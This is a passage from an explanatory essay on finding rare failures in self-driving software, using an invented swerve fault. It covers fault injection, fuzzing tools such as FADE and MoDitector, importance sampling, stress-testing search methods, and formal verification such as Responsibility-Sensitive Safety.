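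Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them from a description of the fault. They estimate this cuts preparation time 72-fold. About 89% of its tests for the modular system compiled and ran, compared with 55% from an untrained model. While building the training examples, they rejected any test in which the planned fault never took effect. This check matters for premise 1 because a test whose injected value never arrives is no more likely to activate the fault than an ordinary drive is.

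### Fuzzing

A tester needs some reason to try an estimate as high as 0.6. Fuzzing mostly removes that need, because a fuzzer is a program that automatically generates large numbers of inputs and feeds them to a component to see if any make it fail.

Koopman and Wagner's interface tests are a targeted form of fuzzing. Testers compile a dictionary of ordinary and exceptional values for each type of data, and a program draws random combinations from it. Monitors check whether the system stays within safe limits. In robots, these tests exposed clocks that jumped or ran backwards, out-of-date data that the software failed to reject, and lists of nearby objects that changed while another part of the software was using them. Koopman and Wagner report that the method commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed, but they give no counts.

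A dictionary for probabilities would naturally include 0, 1, a negative number and "not a number", the code for a calculation that has no answer, such as zero divided by zero. The value 1 starts the swerve routine at the first attempt, even if the testers don't know there is a threshold. "Not a number" might expose a second fault. Standard computer arithmetic returns false when checking whether it is greater than 0.5, so the car would take no emergency action, however great the danger.

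Random fuzzing does much worse when the trigger is one exact value. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so hitting a particular one would take about 50 days on average at 1,000 tests a second. Hitting two such numbers at once would take over 500 million years. Many fuzzers therefore use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a fuzzer of this kind, called FADE, for sensor faults. They modelled 16 faults in cameras and 8 in LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They then tested Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, in 100 simulated scenarios for each fault. FADE works as follows:

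1. It runs the scenario without the sensor fault, and drops the scenario if the car breaks a safety rule anyway.
2. It injects four random versions of the fault, such as raindrops on the lens with different lengths, angles and transparency.
3. It scores each version by how much closer in time it brings the car to a collision, and how far it moves the car from its original path.
4. It combines and alters the highest-scoring versions, and repeats the process until the best four stay the same for three rounds.

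A tilted LiDAR led to an average of 95 safety violations per 100 scenarios, compared with fewer than one for a tilted camera. Colour errors, which cameras can make at sunset, led to failures that would have been hard to predict. Apollo mistook green lights for red when the image had a red tint, and with a yellow tint it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. FADE also found more violations than random selection did with the same number of faults.

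Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They succeeded in 60% of cases with a partly covered lens, 82% with a tilted LiDAR, and 92% with a strong light aimed at both sensors. They chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation and would not damage the equipment, so these rates may not hold for the other faults.

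### Aiming at one module

An injected error often makes no difference to the driving. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated trips that an open-source driving system called Pylot had completed normally, and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. They did this three times, with these average results:

| Module output | Smallest error | Trips that failed | Largest error | Trips that failed |
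|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: outlines of objects | 10% | 3% | 50% | 19% |
| Prediction: paths of other road users | 0.1 m | 1% | 1 m | 45% |
| Planning: the car's own path | 0.1 m | 3% | 0.5 m | 31% |

Most trips had no failure, even with the largest errors. The trigger had fired, but the third condition for detection requires the error to affect the car's behaviour in a way that causes a failure, and on those trips it did not. Whether an error causes a failure depends on the scene, so a tester who picks ordinary scenes at random will waste most runs.

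MoDitector, a tool Wang and colleagues built later, changes the simulated traffic and weather, rather than the modules' outputs, until the chosen module makes a mistake by itself and the car collides. This search is narrower than general searches through simulated traffic, which tend to find the same weak parts repeatedly. Two earlier tools produced 363 collisions in Pylot, and the control module alone was at fault in only five of them.

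MoDitector gives a scenario a higher score when the chosen module makes larger errors, the other modules make smaller errors on average, and the car comes closer to other objects. It makes small changes to high-scoring scenarios and large changes to low-scoring ones. Across four modules and four traffic situations, it found an average total of 216.7 collisions attributable to a single module, compared with 79.0 for the best general tool. Failures in the control module were the hardest to trigger, with 14.3 collisions compared with 7.0 for the best general tool.

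### Deciding whether the behaviour was wrong

Once testers can fire a trigger at will, the test oracle may be the limiting factor. The table compares three oracles for the invented car, with the estimate set to 0.6 and a cyclist in the lane in one run in twenty.

| What the oracle checks | Faulty swerves it catches | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program stopped working | None | No number is enough |
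| Whether the car hit anything | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Whether the car checked the lane before swerving | All | 1 |

Simple fuzzers often use the first oracle, and would run the swerve routine thousands of times without reporting a problem. The third oracle needs a written requirement and a log of what the software did. It can also be too lenient, since a routine that checked the lane but ignored the result would pass every time. The collision oracle would eventually catch that routine, so it makes sense to use it alongside the third.

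An oracle can also measure how close the car came to a collision. Nascimento and colleagues argue that a test that counts only collisions may miss a shrinking safety margin. In their simulations, the closest distance to another vehicle averaged 8.6 metres in ordinary runs and 7.0 metres in runs with injection. The argument is sound, but these figures support it poorly. The distance shrank by 1.62 metres at an injection probability of 1% and by 1.52 metres at 25%. Many of the 1% runs contained no injected errors, so the errors can hardly explain a drop that large, and the ordinary and injection runs probably differed in some other way. Runs with the injection software switched on but changing nothing would help to check this.

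Testers can't say exactly what the right output would have been for much of what a driving system does, which software engineers call the oracle problem. The problem is least severe for perception in simulation, because the simulator holds the true position of every object. For planning, MoDitector checks only whether the planned path crosses another road user's predicted path. For control, it checks whether the car followed the plan.

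Wang and colleagues tested these judgements by rerunning each collision with the suspect module's output replaced by a correct one. About 89% of the collisions attributed to perception or prediction disappeared, which is good evidence for those attributions. All of the collisions attributed to planning or control also disappeared, but this is weaker evidence. Many different plans could have been acceptable, so the replacement was to brake at once, and hard braking would prevent many collisions whatever their cause. MoDitector also considers only errors in the last half second before a collision, whereas in the Uber crash the software first misclassified the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact.

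### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares two runs whose outputs should be related in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. For example, a detector should find as many pedestrians in a slightly darkened photograph as in the original. Tian and colleagues cite several uses of this method on driving perception, including work by Zhou and colleagues that combined it with fuzzing to find errors in LiDAR obstacle detection. FADE uses a similar oracle, under which a car that drives safely without a sensor fault should also drive safely with one.

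In the swerve example, the tester first sets the estimate to 0.6 with the cycle lane empty, and the car swerves right. The tester then repeats the run with an object in the space the car moved into. A car that took account of that space would usually do something different, but this one follows the same path. The two runs expose the fault without anyone having to work out the ideal manoeuvre. A program could run the same check after every sudden manoeuvre in a simulation, even if no one had thought about cycle lanes.

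But the expected relation can be wrong. If not swerving meant hitting a group of pedestrians, a well-designed car might take the same path in both runs, and the test would report a fault that does not exist. Someone still has to review the results, though reviewing a few suspicious pairs is much less work than judging every run.

### Whether the injected state could really happen

If a tester writes in 0.6 while the perception software reports an empty street, the system's state contradicts itself. This may never happen on the road, in which case a failure in the test may not matter. Nascimento and colleagues accept that the results are meaningful only if the injected faults are realistic, and they link each error they inject to plausible causes, such as a camera that has drifted out of alignment. A tester can instead make another simulated car pull out sharply, so that the estimator itself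 calculates 0.6. This keeps the state consistent but gives the tester less control over the exact value.

Developers can also be wrong about what is impossible, as the Ariane 5 engineers were when they left a number conversion unprotected. If a tester had fed that conversion an oversized value, the guidance unit would have shut down, but someone might well have dismissed the result as unrealistic. When the fix is as simple as adding a range check or checking the next lane, it is usually better to make it than to argue about whether the state can occur.

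### What a test of the response leaves out

Testing the emergency routine does not test the estimator that triggers it. If the estimator misses a real hazard, the routine never starts. If it raises more false alarms than expected, the routine has more chances to fail. With one trigger per 100,000 miles instead of one per 10 million, showing that the routine meets the target of one failure per 10 billion miles would require 300,000 failure-free demands instead of 3,000.

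Testers therefore have to measure the trigger rate separately, which takes much less driving than measuring the failure rate. Suppose a fleet drives 30 million miles with the release version of the estimator, and the estimate never passes 0.5. By the rule of three, the trigger arises less than once in 10 million miles, with 95% confidence. If the routine also completes 3,000 injected demands without a failure, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, also with 95% confidence. Together, these bounds imply less than one harmful swerve per 10 billion miles, with at least 90% confidence. This method replaces tens of billions of road miles with 30 million, but only if the injected demands resemble real ones, and testers have no real examples to copy if the fleet has never encountered the trigger.

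### Knowing where to write and what

The swerve fault is easy to reach because a single number passes from one component to another. Testers can list such interfaces from the software's design and fuzz them all without suspecting any particular one, so premise 3 is false for triggers of this kind.

Testers can still miss a failure if they choose the wrong values to inject. When Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived positions of other vehicles by 25 degrees to the right, the odds of a collision rose sevenfold. Rotating them to the left by any amount made no significant difference, probably because all the traffic came from one side. A tester who tried only leftward rotations would have concluded that the car could cope with a misaligned camera.

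Other triggers do not correspond to a value at any interface. In Koopman's stop-sign example, the right action depends on whether the person with a hand on the sign's pole is a road worker. A driving system not designed to make this distinction has no variable for it, so a tester has nothing to set and must build the scene instead.

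## Searching simulated traffic for the conditions that cause failure

A tester can simulate a dangerous scene only after thinking of it. A search program partly removes that limit by running the driving software in simulated traffic, measuring how close each run came to a failure, and using the results to choose the next runs. If such a program can find failures that nobody suspected, premise 3 is false for triggers that arise from traffic as well as for values that a tester can enter directly.

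In the swerve example, suppose a tester who has never thought about cycle lanes lets a program vary the positions and speeds of the cars and cyclists around a junction. The program makes more runs like the ones that come closest to a crash. Eventually another car pulls out sharply while a cyclist is alongside, the estimate passes 0.5, and the invented car swerves into the cyclist. The program can find this failure even if the tester never suspected that cyclists mattered, as long as the simulation includes them.

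### Finding a failure and measuring how likely it is

Search tools have different aims. Falsification tools look for any failure, which is enough to prove that a fault exists. Other tools look for the most likely failures, so that developers know what to fix first. Estimation tools calculate the probability of failure, which developers need to support a safety claim. For the invented car, a falsification tool might return a collision in which three cars pull out at once during a hailstorm. A tool that looks for likely failures should return a failure involving one car and one cyclist on an ordinary street, and an estimation tool should return a failure rate of 1 in 200 million miles.

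Estimation is very expensive with plain simulation, which draws every run from a model of ordinary traffic. Let p be the probability that a run fails, and N the number of runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p:

relative error ≈ √((1 − p) / (Np))

When p is small, estimating it to a relative error of ε therefore takes about 1/(pε²) runs. If p is one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 will fail. If each run covers one mile, measuring how often the invented car swerves at a cyclist would take 20 billion runs.

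### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects the result. Let x stand for everything that happens in a run, P(x) for the probability of x in ordinary traffic, and F(x) for the outcome, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure is the sum over all possible runs:

p = Σ F(x) P(x)

Now let q(x) be the probability of x in the altered traffic. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

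p = Σ F(x) [P(x) / q(x)] q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of F(x) P(x)/q(x) over runs in the altered traffic. A tester can therefore run N simulations there and calculate

estimate of p = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

The weight w corrects for the altered traffic changing how often scenes occur. If a scene becomes 1,000 times more common, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

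Suppose again that p is one in a million, and that 10% of the altered runs fail, all with equal weights. Each weight must be one in 100,000, because 10% of that is one in a million. Only the number of failed runs is uncertain, so the relative error is √(0.9 / (0.1N)). It falls to 10% at 900 runs, while plain simulation needs 100 million runs to reach the same error.

The swerve example shows where the weights come from. Suppose the estimate passes 0.5 only when another car pulls out sharply, which happens once in 10 million one-mile runs, and a cyclist is in the lane in one in 20 runs. The tester makes each of these happen in half the runs, independently. A run with both has a weight of (1/10,000,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/20 ÷ 1/2), or 1 in 50 million. A quarter of the runs have both and end in a collision, so the estimated collision rate is a quarter of 1 in 50 million, or the correct 1 in 200 million.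 The tester needs 300 runs to get a relative error of 10%.

That tester already knew which two conditions to make more common. In an ideal altered traffic, every run would fail, and each failure would occur in proportion to its real-world probability. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that every weight would then equal p, and the estimate would be exact. But nobody can construct that traffic without already knowing p, so practical methods try to approach it by learning from earlier runs.

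### How an estimate can be precise and wrong

Suppose a car pulling out causes one failure per million runs, and low sun in the camera separately causes four. The search has found only the first condition, and its altered traffic contains no low sun. After 900 runs the estimate is one in a million with a relative error of 10%, although the true figure is five in a million. More runs would reduce the relative error but leave the estimate near one in a million, and the results would not show that anything was missing. The derivation does not hold here because q(x) is zero for some runs that fail.

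The usual protection is a defensive mixture, which draws some runs from the search's altered traffic and the rest from ordinary traffic. Every failure then has some chance of appearing, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the test. But developers usually run the test only once. With 1,800 runs, half of them from ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing a low-sun failure is about 1 in 280. If one appears, the estimate jumps to roughly 1 in 900, which is more than 200 times too high. Otherwise it stays near one in a million, which is too low.

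Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, deal with this by calculating an upper bound that allows for failures the search has missed. The assurance company DNV, where one of the researchers works, calls the procedure "find, target, certify" in DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It works as follows:

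1. A statistical model predicts from the runs so far which starting conditions lead to failure. It chooses new runs mostly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then draws a shape around the predicted failures.
2. A share α of the test runs starts inside that shape. The others start from conditions drawn from ordinary operation, which keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α).
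3. The weighted failures give an estimate and an upper bound on the true probability:

p ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results and β is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. The last term limits how much a tester can conclude when the search has found few failures or none.

Dietrich and colleagues applied this method to a car braking behind another car and to a four-rotor drone. The car's true failure probability was about 0.8%, and the bound approached it much faster than one from plain simulation. The drone's true failure probability was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation. The shape around the predicted failures had missed some of the drone's failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the runs from it.

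The formula is less useful for failures much rarer than these, such as the one in the swerve example. With half the runs from ordinary operation and β set at 5%, its last term alone stays above one in a million until there are about 17 million runs. By the rule of three, 3 million plain simulation runs without a failure are enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Importance sampling can produce an estimate from 900 runs, but a guarantee that covers undiscovered failures still takes millions of runs.

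### The curse of rarity

Because failures are rare, it is hard to learn which conditions cause them, just as it is hard to find them by chance. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use "curse of rarity" to mean the combination of very rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of every road user. As a result, nearly all the data contain almost no information about the dangerous events. The problem grows as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from.

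O'Kelly and colleagues made an early attempt to overcome this with the cross-entropy method. Their program simulated thousands of highway drives, took the most dangerous 1%, shifted the traffic model towards them, and repeated this up to 100 times. In the resulting traffic, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. This traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For an event with a probability of roughly one in 100,000, the estimate from 100,000 runs had a standard error of 8.9 in a million, compared with 14.1 in a million for plain simulation. That improvement is useful, but too small for a fault as rare as the one in the swerve routine.

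Long drives are a further problem, because a run's weight is the product of one factor for each decision that the altered traffic changes. Suppose there are 100 such decisions, and each multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is about 5 billion. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on a few runs with enormous weights, which a test would probably never include. Liu and Feng report that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes for this reason.

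In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated traffic in which the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, and a selected vehicle makes a dangerous move only at selected moments. Every other decision leaves the weight unchanged. A neural network learns which vehicle should act, when and how, through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. The "dense" version trains only on moments when a crash is near. In one demonstration this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while an ordinary version trained on all the data made no progress.

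The basic experiment used drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Measuring the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million drives in plain simulation and an average of 91,000 with the new method, about 2,100 times fewer. In ordinary simulated traffic 1.58 drives in 10 million ended in a crash, compared with 3.2 in 1,000 in the altered traffic, so each crash in the altered traffic counted on average as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving in test miles as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. This is within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 that Feng and colleagues report across their experiments, but well above the 2,100 in the basic experiment.

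One variant in that study trained the network on the same altered traffic that the network was producing. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had also run 234 million drives in unaltered traffic for comparison. The same check would take billions of drives for a failure as rare as the harmful swerve.

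### A fault that nobody was looking for

The most direct evidence against premise 3 comes from simulated whole trips in which Autoware got stuck at roundabouts. Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, using importance sampling to make other drivers more dangerous, and did so without using any knowledge of Autoware's code. At one small roundabout, a car edged in slightly as Autoware was going round. Autoware tried to plan a new path, hit an internal error and stopped for good.

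This happened only in merges where the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Nobody had known of this trigger, so nobody could have staged it, but the simulation produced it.

The second weakness found in the same laps was that Autoware did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had right of way. The third, which the manual already described, was that Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights, so the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light.

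However, Autoware is an easier test than a commercial system. Its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, or 1,000 times the human rate, so even plain simulation would have produced crashes quickly.

### Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position, but does not control the vehicle itself. It looks for a sequence of errors that ends in a collision.

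Both methods need a noise model, which assigns a probability to every sequence of errors. Warner and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero that widens with distance. The standard deviation is 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and about 20 centimetres across the road for a vehicle one lane's width to the side.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning:

1. At each time step, a neural network chooses an error to add to the perceived position.
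2. The planner reacts to the false position, and the simulator moves both vehicles.
3. Each error adds the logarithm of its probability to the network's score, so an unlikely error costs more than a likely one.
4. A run that ends without a collision receives a large penalty, which increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles. A collision receives no penalty.
5. The network adjusts its choices to improve its total score, and the process repeats.

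The best possible score therefore belongs to the likeliest sequence of errors that still causes a collision.

Diffusion-based failure sampling works with whole sequences instead of single steps. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Many image generators use the same kind of model.

1. The program draws 500 error sequences from the noise model and simulates each one.
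2. It scores every sequence by how close the truck came to the other vehicle.
3. It keeps the closest 30% and trains the diffusion model on them.
4. The diffusion model generates 500 new sequences, and the process repeats.

The diffusion model learns a range of dangerous sequences, so it should find more varied failures than a network that keeps improving one successful strategy.

### What happened to the truck

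| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | None | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Collisions were much harder to produce with the planner than with the simple driver models in earlier research, one of which collided in 40% of plain runs. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 plain runs, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate under this noise model is 0.15%. Both searches still found collisions, at a computing cost of about two cents each with adaptive stress testing and about 52 cents each with diffusion-based sampling, excluding training.

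Adaptive stress testing looks far better only if one ignores how unlikely its errors were. The average log-probabilities of the two methods differ by about 1,380. If these are natural logarithms, the gap is equivalent to replacing 110 perfect readings with readings that were each wrong by five standard deviations. The comparison is rough, because a run that lasts longer before the collision accumulates a lower total. Still, the noise model implies that error sequences like those from adaptive stress testing would practically never occur on the road, whereas those from diffusion-based sampling were about as likely as ordinary noise.

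The likelihood gap matters because adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failures. In this study, it found failures that were frequent in testing but extremely unlikely, and they all followed a similar pattern. The network even added errors to the right that did not contribute to the collision before adding the errors to the left that caused it. The results are still good evidence that the planner has a weak point, and developers could use them to look for the cause. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in five metres nearer or farther, the trained network still caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. But the 94.6% collision rate was measured under errors chosen to cause collisions, and the study does not convert it into a rate for ordinary driving.

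The diffusion-based sample contained nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classified four as unavoidable, because preventing them would have taken a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck's brakes can deliver. They attributed the other five to the planner. This classification may understate the planner's role, because braking late can itself make a collision unavoidable. On average, the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds by 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration did not pass the limit until 0.23 seconds before impact.

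The noise model is also assumed rather than measured. Warner and colleagues treat it as a specification for the sensors, and argue that a truck whose sensors make smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. But safety also depends on whether the errors are independent. The collisions needed a run of errors to the left, which is very improbable if each error is independent of the one before. Such runs could be common in a truck whose camera has drifted out of alignment, because the camera would keep making errors in the same direction.

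### Starting from near misses

Another group of tools saves effort by starting from simulations that nearly failed. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) describe one, called Foresee, in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Foresee takes a simulated drive that ended safely and finds the moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path. It cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest moments, makes a small change, such as replacing the nearest vehicle with a faster model or altering its steering, and runs the clip again.

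In a study of 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than choosing moments at random. Combined with the traffic-altering tool DriveFuzz, it exposed up to 94% more failures than DriveFuzz alone. But it added only up to 6.74% to the failures that the original simulations had already found.

For the swerve routine, this use of near misses works better than extrapolating from them statistically, because extrapolation cannot show what the routine does once it runs. Foresee would take a drive in which the estimate reached 0.4, make the other vehicle a little faster and run it again. If the change is large enough to push the estimate past 0.5, the routine runs and testers can see the effect of the missing check. A collision check will catch the fault only if the clip includes a cyclist in the lane.

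### Deciding which failures count

A program rewarded for causing collisions can learn to ram the tested car. Such a collision isn't evidence of a fault in the software, so recent tools try to exclude it. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision as valid only if the other vehicle kept a safe distance when it started its manoeuvre. The tool first learns manoeuvres that cause valid collisions, then replays them from different starting positions and speeds. In a simple two-lane simulation with one other car, it found 60% to 70% more valid failures than reinforcement learning alone.

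In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a driver model from a United Nations regulation to judge whether a careful and competent human driver would have avoided each collision their tool generated. By that standard, the tested software could have avoided 88.7% of the collisions in city traffic, about twice the share for the best rival tool. The share fell to 57.5% at German roundabouts. In city traffic, it fell to 73.8% when they counted only collisions that were avoidable under all three driver models they tried.

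Filtering makes the results more credible, but it could also hide the fault in the swerve routine, because the estimate passes 0.5 mainly when somebody else drives very badly. If another car cuts in too close and the invented car swerves into a cyclist, a filter that rejects every run with an unsafe cut-in would discard the collision. The tester needs to examine the invented car's response even though the car did not cause the emergency. A better filter would evaluate that response separately, for instance by checking whether a careful driver would have hit the cyclist.

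### What a search cannot reach

A search explores only the variables that the tester lets it change. The truck study varied errors in the perceived position of one vehicle during a cut-in, so it could not have found a failure that depends on rain, a wrong speed reading or a pedestrian. A simulated town without cycle lanes will never show the invented car hitting a cyclist. A search can reproduce Koopman's stop-sign example only if the simulator contains road workers who hold signs. Premise 3 is therefore false for unsuspected combinations of things the simulator contains, but it still holds for anything that nobody thought to include.

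The simulation must also run the component that produces the trigger. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the planner the true positions of all objects, so a fault triggered by a perception mistake could not have appeared in any of the 3,500 laps. The truck study replaced real perception errors with assumed ones. O'Kelly and colleagues ran a system that drove from simulated camera images, but those simulations were about 15 times slower, so they used half as many runs for their estimate. In the swerve example, a simulator that calculates the collision risk from exact positions would replace the estimator with a stub, and the search would find when the stub's output passes 0.5, rather than the estimator's.

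A search can use a stand-in for the driving software to choose what to test without reporting false failures, as long as the real software runs in the test. Liu and colleagues rate each move another driver could make by how often people make it and how likely it is to cause a crash. They calculate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of Autoware, the software being tested. If Autoware fails where a human would not, the search will seldom test those situations.

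*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by correcting the stand-in during the test. If the test allows many runs, the method retrains the stand-in on the real system's results; if it allows only a few, the method adjusts only the weights in a combination of simpler models. It also draws a fixed share of the tests from ordinary conditions, so the search would reach every failing condition in the simulation if it ran forever, but those tests find very rare conditions no faster than plain simulation does.

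### How to measure whether a simulation is realistic

All these estimates describe simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because, on average, it gives the same answer as plain simulation. This does not show whether the simulation matches real roads. Liu and colleagues identify simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people as the two main sources of mismatch.

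One way to check the simulated driving is to compare its crash statistics with real ones. Human drivers in the simulated town crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types was close to that of the city of Ann Arbor. Some of this agreement results from how the simulation was adjusted. The simulated drivers crash because they occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle, and Liu and colleagues adjust how often each kind of error occurs until the crash types match real statistics. A more demanding check would use data that were not used in the adjustment, such as crashes in another city. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

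A simulation can also match the overall crash rate and still be wrong about how often rare crashes happen. A type of crash as rare as the harmful swerve, at one per 200 million miles, accounts for less than 0.2% of crashes when the overall rate is three per million miles. If the simulation made it ten times too common, the overall rate would rise by about 1.5%, less than the difference between the simulated and real rates in the Michigan comparison.

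Another check is to repeat simulated failures with a real vehicle. Tian and colleagues did this for sensor faults and reported reproduction rates of 60% to 92%. Liu and colleagues drove a real car with Autoware around a test track among virtual vehicles, and saw several kinds of crash that the simulation had also produced. They do not report a crash rate for the track, so their results show that such crashes can happen outside the simulator, but not that they happen as often there. Warner and colleagues did not compare their truck simulations with real driving.

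Importance sampling makes it easy to correct a wrong assumption about how common a condition is in real traffic. The weights depend on that frequency, and a tester can recalculate them without running the simulations again. If a survey finds cyclists in the lane in one case out of ten instead of one in twenty, the 300 runs from the swerve example give a new estimate of 1 in 100 million miles. Recalculating the weights cannot correct for a simulated car that brakes better than the real one, because the difference in braking changes which runs fail.

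## What proof and code analysis can show without running the trigger

A program can find the missing lane check in the swerve routine's code without running the trigger. Premise 4, that only running the trigger would reveal the fault, is therefore false for this routine. It is harder to say how far such methods extend, because driving software is much larger than one routine and every proof depends on assumptions about the road, the sensors and the rest of the system.

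### Asking about every input at once

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. A simple tool might verify that every path to a sharp steering command includes a lane check. It would follow the path from "risk above 0.5" to "steer right" and report that the check is missing. Other tools calculate the range of values each variable can take and warn if a variable might overflow. The Ariane 5 developers had in effect obtained such a warning about the variable whose overflow led to the rocket's destruction, but they left it unprotected.

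Symbolic execution analyzes a program using symbols instead of numbers and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. Let r be the collision estimate, and let c be true if a cyclist is in the lane. The path that steers right has the condition r > 0.5. An engineer can then use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether any input makes r > 0.5 while c is true.

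The solver might return r = 0.51 with c true, which the engineer can run as an ordinary test. If the developers add the lane check, the condition for steering right becomes "r > 0.5 and c is false". No input can meet this condition while c is true, so the solver reports that none exists. This result covers every possible value of r.

The solver would find the input just as quickly if the estimate passed 0.5 once in 10 trillion miles instead of once in 10 million, because its search doesn't depend on how likely the input is. A solver can also usually use the comparisons in the code to work out exact values that random fuzzing would almost never hit. The main obstacle is the number of paths. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches in a row has about a billion paths, and loops add more.

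Model checking explores the states that a system can reach over time, so it is suitable for finding timing faults. For example, the repaired swerve routine checks the lane using a camera image 0.3 seconds old. If each step in the model is a tenth of a second, a cyclist riding at 6 metres per second covers 0.6 metres per step. A cyclist who starts 1.5 metres from the car's path can therefore enter it on the third step. Bounded model checking looks for violations only within a fixed number of steps, so a limit of two would miss this one.

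### Controllers that engineers have verified

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, get round that limit by first calculating a set of safe states within which it is always possible to keep the car. The model checker then only has to check that one step of the controller from any state in the set ends in the set. If it always does, the car stays safe for any number of steps. The paper applies this method to the code of seven types of controller for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, including some neural networks. The checks took minutes on a standard workstation.

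Cruise control and lane keeping depend on each other, because no steering controller can hold a lane on a bend at every speed. Nenchev and colleagues handle this with assume-guarantee contracts. The lane-keeping proof assumes that the car's speed stays within a limit, and the cruise-control proof has to show that it does.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proved that an abstract model of Autoware's path-following controller reaches its target point within set margins. The model allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits, so the proof covers every controller that respects those limits. Ishii then checked how closely Autoware kept to them in simulated drives, and found that it reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

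These are substantial results about real driving software, but neither project verified a complete driving system. Both controllers get their information about the road from other components.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some researchers start from driving rules instead of code. Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), compliance with these rules is meant to guarantee collision avoidance as a theorem.

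The rule for following another car shows how this works. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a condition of this kind for a single highway lane. In the main case, the gap between the cars must satisfy

gap > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the car's speed, a its acceleration, T its longest reaction time and b the braking it can always achieve. The car ahead has speed u and can brake at up to B. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to react and stop, and the last term is the distance the car ahead covers if it brakes as hard as it can. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with a = 0, T = 1 second, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed 20 + 40 − 25 = 35 metres.

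A car that brakes whenever its next action would break the condition will provably never hit the car ahead, however long the trip lasts and whatever the other car does within its limits. Simulation can't establish this for trips of any length, because every simulation ends.

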